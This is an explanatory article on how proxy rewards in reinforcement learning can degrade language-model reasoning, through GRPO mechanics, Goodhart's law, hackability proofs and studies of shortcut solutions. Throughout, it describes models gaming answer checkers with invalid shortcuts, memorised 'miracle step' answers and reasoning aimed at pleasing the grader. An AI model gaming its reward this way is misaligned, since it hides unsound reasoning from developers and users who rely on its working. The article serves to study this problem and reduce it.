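# Reward hacking and proxy objectives as a cause of degraded reasoning in trained language models

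## How models are trained to reason and how reasoning can get worse

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a hard problem, most current models write out their working, which researchers call the chain of thought, before stating an answer. The chain of thought helps models solve problems they would otherwise get wrong, and it is the closest thing users have to an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

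Developers improve the chain of thought largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring has to be practical to repeat millions of times, so the score is based on something like a match with a known answer, a passed software test or a judge's approval. None of these is the same as good reasoning, so training can raise the score even as the steps stop following from one another or the text becomes unrelated to the answer.

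Models trained this way have proved major open theorems in mathematics, so they do not lack ability in general. But training can worsen particular qualities of a model's reasoning even while the model gets more answers right.

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to continue ordinary text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then moves on to Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Lambert divides the training after this stage into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format by example. Preference fine-tuning pushes the model towards the style that people like. The newest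 kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program to check each answer and return the reward.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Verma (2026) describes one training step in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs. The trainer draws a batch of questions, and the policy writes several complete attempts at each one. The attempts differ because the policy picks its tokens partly at random. A reward function scores each attempt, and the trainer subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's advantage. The trainer then adjusts the model to make the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and the tokens of below-average attempts less probable. The process repeats with the adjusted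 policy.

In Verma's example, the four attempts in a group score 1, 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. To see what these scores omit, suppose the question is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms and a program compares each final answer with 1/4.

| Working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Divides top and bottom by 8, then stops | 2/8 | 0 | −0.5 |
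| Divides by 16, but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 3 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Crosses out the two sixes | 1/4 | 1 | +0.5 |

Training now reinforces dividing by 16 and crossing out the sixes equally, even though crossing out the sixes is an invalid method that would wrongly turn 26/68 into 2/8. Training also makes the attempt that divides by 8 less likely, although every step in it is valid and it only stops one step early.

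This method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO gets the baseline from attempts it needs anyway, and since the whole group answers the same question, as Verma points out, the difficulty of the question cancels out. In its original form GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores:

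A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued against dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They also found that another term in the formula favours long wrong answers.

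When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish good reasoning steps from bad ones within that attempt.

The attempts in a group also have to differ in score. If all four score 1, the average is 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the strength of GRPO's update when k of G attempts are right as √(k(G − k))/G, multiplied by the contrast between right and wrong attempts. The factor is 0.5 for two right out of four, about 0.43 for one out of four, and 0 for none or all of them. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run on a 32-billion-parameter model because 70% of its steps showed no reward and no loss, but those were questions that every attempt had got wrong. Unanimous success matters more for the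 quality of reasoning, because once the policy always gets a question right, a careful derivation and a lucky one both have an advantage of zero, and training with an answer checker can't distinguish them.

Two mechanisms limit how much the policy changes during training. A clip limits how much one update can change the probability of a token, typically to within about 20% of its starting value. Many runs also add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty. They reason that it is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate, and that a rule-based checker does not lose accuracy as the policy drifts. That may well be true when the checker grades the answer, but it does not protect the reasoning, which the checker does not score.

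The best-known demonstration comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model without fine-tuning it first. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

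### Where the rewards come from

A program computed R1-Zero's reward from two equally weighted components. The first was for correctness. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, it compiled the attempt and ran it against prepared tests. The second component rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. Guo and colleagues chose this design because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. A reward that depends only on the final answer or result is called an outcome reward.

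Developers can also score each step of the reasoning with a process reward model, which is trained for that purpose. *DeepSeekMath* tried this alongside outcome scoring. It set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that token's step onwards, so training can make some steps of an attempt more likely and others less likely.

However, many requests people make of a model have no answer key. For these, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. A language model can also make the comparisons. To train DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, on general questions, Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model compare pairs of responses. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and they kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear margin. The reward model they trained on these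 judgements scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

Each of these scores is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the true objective, a right answer reached by good reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), for a question x and an output y, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Where the gap occurs depends on the source of the reward. A reward model trained on human choices may score an authoritative tone or neat formatting too highly. A model judge has its own blind spots. An answer checker does not check the steps, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same score.

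Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that harm it. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. Reward hacking does not require the model to intend anything. A policy can learn to cross out the sixes without planning to deceive the checker, because the trick scored well and training made it more probable.

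The longer version of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents a case in which the reward rose during training against a helpfulness reward model while the trained model's performance on problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, declined. The evidence is a single training curve, and it does not trace the decline to a fault in the model's reasoning. Even so, DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, and it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

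### Five qualities of reasoning

"Good reasoning" covers several properties, and training can improve one while damaging another. The most obvious is validity, which means each step follows from what came before. Crossing out the sixes is invalid even when it gives the right answer.

A chain of thought can be perfectly valid and still idle, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure whether the answer depends on the text. They cut the chain off after each token in turn and force the model to answer at once. If its eventual answer is already as probable after ten tokens as after a thousand, the other 990 did very little. Their score, causal importance of reasoning, averages the difference over all T cutting points:

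CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer given the first k tokens, p_T is its probability given the whole chain, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two differ. A score of zero means the answer came from the question alone.

A reader also has to be able to follow the text and check it. Yu and colleagues test a version of this with a second model, GPT-4o-mini. They delete the answer from the chain of thought and have the second model work out an answer from the chain alone, then again from the chain and the question together. If the two answers agree, they count the chain as sufficient. They acknowledge that the test is lenient, since a chain can pass with steps missing. Human readers may need more. The chains of thought behind R1-Zero's 77.9% score were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

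Models also state or imply how confident they are in their answers. Stated confidence is accurate when it matches how often the model is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. If only six in ten are correct, a user who relies on the stated confidence will trust the model too much, even if its arguments are good.

The remaining quality is economy, which means reaching the answer without needless text. Hard problems take a lot of working, and R1-Zero's attempts grew longer as its accuracy rose during training, so length alone is not a defect. However, Guo and colleagues consider it a fault that the finished R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions.

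A chain can have some of these qualities without the others. Yu and colleagues note that a chain can be detailed and easy to check but have no bearing on the answer, or drive the answer but be too vague for an outsider to check. Accuracy also doesn't always rise with readability. An early version of R1, which DeepSeek had trained on a small set of readable, conversational examples, scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Further training raised the score to 79.8% in the final R1.

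### What counts as degraded

Reasoning is degraded if it is worse on a stated quality than it was before training, or worse than the same model would have produced under a better reward, regardless of any change in accuracy. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions.

Yu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, before and after RLVR on 40 reasoning tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On nearly half the tasks, then, training that rewarded right answers reduced the chain of thought's influence on the answer. Both scores reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They think the scores probably fell on other tasks because the model could solve many of them without reasoning in text. On the tasks that ended with low scores, training the model to answer directly, with no chain of thought, gave about the same accuracy.

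Comparing a model's reasoning before and after training can miss a loss caused by the choice of reward. Suppose 40% of a model's chains of thought are valid before training and 50% are valid after it, but a different reward on the same problems would have raised the figure to 70%. The model has improved, but its score is 20 points lower than it would have been with the other reward. Comparing two rewards in otherwise similar runs also gives better evidence about the cause, because a drop since the start of training could come from something else in the procedure.

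Yu and colleagues also ran this comparison and found that adding causal importance and sufficiency to the outcome reward improved both while maintaining accuracy. DeepSeek tested an extra reward for readability on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward equaled the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the intended language. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent and mathematical performance held, but coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop to make the text more readable.

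## Goodhart's law as an explanation, stated precisely

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Policymakers then hoped to steer the economy using statistical relationships between the money supply and other quantities. Goodhart observed that such a relationship tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The familiar wording, about a measure that becomes a target, came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities.

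Neither wording specifies whether the thing being measured gets worse when people pursue the measure, or only improves more slowly than the measure does. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the stronger version, in which optimising a proxy improves the true objective at first, but harms it once the correlation between them breaks down. The claim that the reward caused a model's reasoning to decline during training requires this stronger version.

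### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a proxy diverge from the goal. In the mildest, called regressional, scores contain noise, so picking the highest score means picking partly for luck.

Suppose a trainer samples sixteen chains of thought for one question and keeps the one that a judge model rates highest. Let the judge's rating X̂ be the chain's true quality X plus an independent error Z, with both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a chain with rating x̂:

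E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and error vary equally, half of any apparent advantage is real. The winning chain will typically score about 2.5 points above average, where a point is one standard deviation of quality, but its quality will be only about 1.25 points above average. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only mechanism, the true reward would always rise with the proxy. So this kind of noise cannot explain reasoning that gets worse.

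Extremal failure, in which the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of cases but not outside it, can degrade reasoning. Perhaps, in the chains that a judge model learned from, those that checked a result once or twice were better than those that never checked. Training against the judge may then push the policy towards chains that check 7 × 8 thirty times, although the judge learned from no ratings of such chains. One remedy is to keep collecting ratings as the policy changes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that only fresh human labels on the trained policy's own outputs can reliably detect this kind of divergence.

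In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated because a third factor causes both, so changing the proxy directly does not change the goal. For example, a model that detects its own mistakes will often write "wait, that can't be right", which makes the phrase a fairly good sign of careful reasoning. But if a trainer rewards the phrase, the model can learn to write it without having detected a mistake.

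In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goal has a reason to make the measure look good while pursuing something else. For example, a policy that has learned how its judge grades might write a chain of thought that satisfies the judge while getting its answer some other way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses Goodhart's law as part of robust delegation, the problem of handing your goals to a successor more intelligent than you. This mechanism should become more serious as models become more capable, but many cases of reward hacking, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, can happen without it.

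### When a proxy is hackable

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a definition that covers all of these mechanisms. Write J\*(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J̃(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, with

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J\*(π′) < J\*(π)

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising it never lowers the true reward.

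Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy is unhackable. Their theorem assumes that the policies under consideration include every slight adjustment of some policy's probabilities (an open set), and that the true reward distinguishes between at least some of these policies. An unhackable proxy must then either give every policy the same average score, which makes it useless, or rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

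Raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward, as simplifying 16/64 shows. Dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4, and so does crossing out the sixes, which is not a valid method. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a right answer reached by a valid method, the proxy is 1 for any right answer, and both are otherwise 0. If training moves two percentage points of probability from dividing by 16, and one point from wrong answers, to crossing out the sixes, accuracy rises by one point but right answers by a valid method fall by two. Because average reward is linear in the probabilities, some shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward unless the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant.

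If developers are only choosing among a finite set of policies, such as a handful of saved versions of a model, there are useful unhackable proxies that don't rank policies exactly as the true reward does. A real network also can't adjust the probability of every possible output independently, so the theorem describes language models only approximately. More importantly, the theorem shows that a harmful shift exists, but not whether training would ever produce it or how much damage it would do.

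### How a habit spreads

Tracking how often a single habit appears can show which way training goes. Consider a simplified training step that multiplies the probability of each output y by exp(ηR(y)), where R is the proxy reward and η sets the strength of the step, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is close to what trainers aim for, because applying the step to the starting model with η = 1/β gives exactly the policy that maximises average reward minus β times its KL divergence from that model.

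Let h(y) be 1 if an output shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, so that the habit's frequency is f = E[h]. After one step the frequency is

f′ = E[h · exp(ηR)] / E[exp(ηR)]

When η is small, exp(ηR) is about 1 + ηR, and therefore

f′ ≈ (f + η E[hR]) / (1 + η E[R]) ≈ f + η (E[hR] − f E[R]) = f + η Cov(h, R)

To first order, the habit's frequency f changes by η times its covariance with reward. For a habit that is either present or absent, this covariance is f(1 − f) times the difference in average reward between outputs with and without it. It doesn't matter why the habit correlates with reward, so a verbal tic that happens to be more common in good solutions will spread along with them.

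Suppose that in half of its samples a model derives the answer carefully and is right 60% of the time. In the other half it guesses, then writes a justification, and is right 70% of the time. This could easily happen on familiar-looking questions, where the model's first guess is usually correct and a long calculation gives it many chances to make a mistake. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

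The covariance between guessing and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, so with η = 1 the approximation puts guessing at 52.5% after one step. The exact figure is slightly lower. The total weight of the guessing samples grows by a factor of 0.7e + 0.3, or about 2.20, and that of the careful ones by 0.6e + 0.4, or about 2.03, which gives 52.0%. If the two accuracies stay the same throughout, repeating the step leads to these results:

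| | Start | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that guess, then justify | 50% | 52% | 69% |
| Right answers overall | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Right answers with a real derivation | 30% | 29% | 18% |

A developer tracking only accuracy would see modest progress, even though the share of samples in which the model reaches the right answer by working it out has fallen by more than a third.

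This result depends heavily on the assumption that the accuracies of deriving and guessing stay the same. That is reasonable if every step uses new questions and the model gets no better at either. If all ten steps instead use one question, and training can raise the probability of each right output individually, accuracy approaches 100%. Guesses then make up only 54% of outputs, and right answers with a real derivation rise from 30% to 46%. Real training lies between these extremes, since models do get better at deriving things. It reduces the amount of sound reasoning only when the model shifts toward guessing faster than it improves at deriving.

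Whether the reward favours guessing or careful derivation also depends on how accurate each is. If careful derivations were right 70% of the time and guesses 60%, the same reward would drive out guessing at the same rate. On hard competition problems a guess is hardly ever right, so a reward for right answers should strongly favour working them out. The risk to reasoning is greatest on questions where a shortcut is right more often than the model's own careful reasoning.

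Reflection AI has tested a similar idea on a large scale. Borrowing from population genetics, its researchers modelled how GRPO changes the frequency f of a behaviour whose reward is g standard deviations above that of the alternatives:

dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · f(1 − f)

Here L is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(f/(1 − f)), and c is a constant for the training recipe. Behaviours with positive g become more common, those with negative g die out, and those with g near zero stay as common as they were. The researchers measured f and g from a few dozen groups of scored attempts before reinforcement learning began. They fitted c on one completed run.

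In a companion equation, the reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within a group. Across 318 runs, the equation's predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Predictions based only on the score the model could reach by taking the best of several attempts correlated at 0.46. With the same constant, the equation for behaviours also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The researchers used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting.

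This is good evidence that selection on reward explains much of what training does to a model, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning. The 0.79 figure concerns gains in the reward itself, and the habits that Reflection AI says it suppressed were stylistic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, addresses the same problem. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They tested the framework on several training pipelines and models, and they argue that measurement would give researchers a common basis for comparing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

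The covariance rule shows why it helps to separate the pressures. If the reward is the sum of a correctness score and a formatting score, the habit's covariance with the reward is the sum of its covariances with the two scores. Guessing an answer and justifying it afterwards might slightly lower the correctness score but greatly raise the formatting score, because the justification comes out neat. The habit would then spread, and a developer who knew only the total reward would probably blame the answer checker.

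### How much optimisation is too much

In the example above, guessing becomes more common from the first step. Training often helps before it does harm, and a small change to the example shows how. Suppose the model starts with 80% garbled attempts that are never right, 15% careful derivations and 5% guesses, with the same accuracies and rule as before.

| | Start | After 6 steps | After 20 steps |
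|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 80.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Careful derivation | 15.0% | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| Guess, then justify | 5.0% | 33.5% | 62.8% |
| Right answers overall | 12.5% | 60.5% | 66.3% |
| Right answers with a real derivation | 9.0% | 37.1% | 22.3% |

For the first six steps, most of the change comes from eliminating garbled attempts, and careful derivation becomes much more common. Once the garbled attempts are gone, guessing grows at the expense of derivation. Accuracy rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

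Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised GPT-3-type models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

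They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms). Two simple formulas fitted the true reward, measured from its starting level:

Best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

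Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, β reflects how quickly overoptimisation undoes the gain, and each method has its own values of both. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β ln d − β = 0, so the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. Best-of-n loses its entire gain when d reaches twice its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

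Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely improved on chance. Policy size mattered little, since the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was also almost the same.

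Simple regressional noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the true reward fell. However, the "true" reward was itself a model. The falling part of the curve shows the scores of two models diverging, and people reading the same responses might have agreed with either. The responses were answers to general instructions, and nobody scored the reasoning behind them. The curves are best read as an early measurement of overoptimisation in general, from models that are now very old.

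Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this pattern occurs in small artificial environments, such as grids to cross and trees to search. They paired random true rewards with proxies that differed from them to varying degrees. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. This percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but the experiments show that an imperfect proxy often does no harm.

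They also explain the turning point geometrically, treating each policy as a point inside a many-sided solid. The point's coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction, and a policy's average reward measures how far the point lies in that direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the point's first moves almost always increase both rewards. Eventually the point hits a face of the solid and can only slide along it. The slide may still increase the proxy reward while pointing more than 90° away from the true reward's direction, so the true reward falls. In the example with garbled attempts, the policy reaches that face when the garbled attempts run out.

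They derive a rule for stopping early from this. Suppose a developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and the next step would move the policy at an angle φ to the proxy. The step can't lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. Stopping before the first step that breaks this condition provably avoids the decline. However, training will sometimes stop while the true reward is still rising. It is also hard to see how a developer would find θ for reasoning, since measuring it directly requires the true reward that the proxy was supposed to replace.

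Most developers who want a limit use a KL penalty instead. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the true score. Its effect on the true score was similar to stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

A more basic problem is that a harmful change can be very small in KL terms. In the first worked example, raising the frequency of guessing from 50% to 69% takes only about 0.08 nats. Replacing careful derivation entirely takes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, far less than the 5.9 nats of picking the best of 1,000 responses. The penalty does provide some protection, because by Pinsker's inequality a habit's frequency cannot change by more than √(KL/2), but 0.08 nats still allows a change of 20 percentage points. Gao and colleagues make the point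 more generally, noting that small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that the KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. Suppose an output's score exceeds its true value by more than M with probability 1/M². A policy can then move one ten-thousandth of its probability onto outputs with errors above a million. Its average proxy reward rises by about 100, but its KL divergence is less than 0.002 nats. The true quality of its outputs hardly changes, because it behaves as before 99.99% of the time. They prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence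 without becoming more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty does improve true quality.

The existing reward models they examined had tails consistent with the light-tailed case. An answer checker that returns only 0 or 1 can't make enormous errors. So this failure is a reason to be careful with unbounded learned scores but has little bearing on RLVR. The more realistic worry for a model whose answers are graded right or wrong is that a slightly more successful bad habit will slowly spread.

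### What the argument needs

An error in the reward is harmful only if it changes rankings. If a judge scores every output half a point too high, the error has no effect under GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes it. A judge can therefore be badly wrong about how good each chain of thought is and still train the model well, if it ranks the better ones higher. The relevant error rate is the selection error, the probability that the judge scores the worse of two outputs higher. Ranking errors also do harm only when they involve outputs that the model actually produces.

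So it matters whether the model can reach the bad habit at all. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run involved about 5.3 million attempts, so a trick with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each attempt would almost certainly never have come up, and training can't reinforce what never appears. But a habit that starts in one sample in a million, with the same advantage that guessing had in the first example, takes about 170 steps to reach half of all samples. Reflection AI's equation is less favourable to rare habits, because the log-odds of a habit found in 1% of attempts rise about 25 times more slowly than those of an equally advantageous habit found in half of them.

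*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks about what will score well. In the toy model, such reasoning takes over even when it starts out rarer, if the training tasks are diverse enough. This seems plausible, since thinking about the grader can help on any task, whereas a trick like crossing out the sixes works only on certain fractions.

Finally, there has to be enough optimisation. After six steps in the example with garbled attempts, the model reasoned far better than it had at the start, even though its reward was flawed and a bad habit was already spreading. Goodhart's law predicts harm only when there is a gap that changes rankings, a bad habit within reach and enough training for that habit to spread. If reasoning gets worse when any of these is missing, the developer should look for another cause.

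## Rewarding only the final answer

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model derived it, guessed it, took a shortcut, or recalled it and wrote a justification afterwards. This is true even if the checker never misjudges an answer. Training can therefore favour derivation only indirectly, if attempts that derive the answer are right more often than attempts that don't.

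### When right answers favour sound reasoning

An argument that training usually does favour it comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of attempts with a correct chain, α the probability that a correct chain leads to a right answer, and β the same probability for an incorrect chain. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the groups are large, the expected advantages under GRPO are

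Correct chain: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

Incorrect chain: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

So when α is greater than β, correct chains have a positive advantage on average and incorrect ones have a negative advantage. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO steadily raises the share of correct chains, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

The assumption that α is greater than β is hard to dispute, since a chain with no mistakes or gaps nearly always ends in the right answer. But the conclusion needs more than that, because training strengthens habits, such as working step by step or guessing, which the model then applies to new questions with mixed success. In the earlier example, the model splits its attempts evenly between derivations, which are right 60% of the time, and guesses, which are right 70% of the time. If successful derivations count as correct chains and everything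 else counts as incorrect, then p is 30%, α is 1 and β is 0.5, so the assumption holds. Yet after ten training steps on new questions, the share of correct chains had fallen to 18%, because every failed derivation counted against the habit of deriving. The theorem fits better when training repeats one question and can adjust each output separately. In that version of the example, the share of correct chains rose to 46%.

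Wen and colleagues acknowledge another exception. A model may pick up an incorrect bias in pretraining that happens to give the right answer to some questions, and RLVR may then reinforce the bias.

### Right answers from unsound working

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, for 200 steps with an outcome reward. Four annotators then studied its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the flaws they found in solutions with correct answers into six kinds.

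| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes x = 1003 after some confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
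| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the size of x | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher would take a mark off for dividing by x without checking that x is nonzero, but a miracle step leaves out the derivation altogether.

Mang and colleagues tested where the miracle steps came from by making the model answer with no working and collecting 64 of its most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised many of the answers in pretraining, though they acknowledge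 that their evidence is correlational. If they are right, the model abandons a failing derivation, writes down the memorised answer, and gets the full reward.

They then replaced the answer check with a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a second, small model was trained to score whole solutions against it from 0 to 10. On the 2024 AIME, the outcome-trained model produced at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 26.7% of problems, compared with 62.6% for the rubric-trained model. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer solutions give more opportunities for small mistakes.

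The two runs differed only in the reward, so the outcome reward produced worse reasoning than the model could have learned. Mang and colleagues could not fully separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of learning from a much stronger model. The comparison also does not show that outcome training made the model's reasoning less valid than it was at the start.

Commercial models also reach right answers by unsound methods. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry for what they call solution hacking, in which a shortcut replaces the step that the problem is meant to test. In a common form, guess-and-verify, the model proposes an answer and checks that it fits the stated conditions, but does not rule out other answers. A panel of three model judges found shortcuts in 2.2% of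 solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Among answers marked right, the share that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

These figures are rough. When Ren and colleagues compared the panel with human experts, the panel missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. They call their rates lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%. Its false-alarm rate must be well below 17% on easy problems, though, or it would have flagged far more than 2.2% of them.

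A shortcut in their sense can also be valid. In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until six in a row multiplied to the given product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was supposed to test number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the check proves the answer is right.

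Their data help show what an outcome reward would select for. The accuracy and shortcut rates imply that Claude Opus 4.7's solutions were right about 43% of the time when they used shortcuts and about 42% of the time when they didn't. If training problems were like these, an outcome reward would put almost no pressure on that model to stop taking shortcuts. For GPT-4.1 the figures were about 7% and 14%, so the reward would favour proper derivations. The comparison is imperfect because models probably take shortcuts on the problems they find hardest.

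Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the rate of right answers without shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts.

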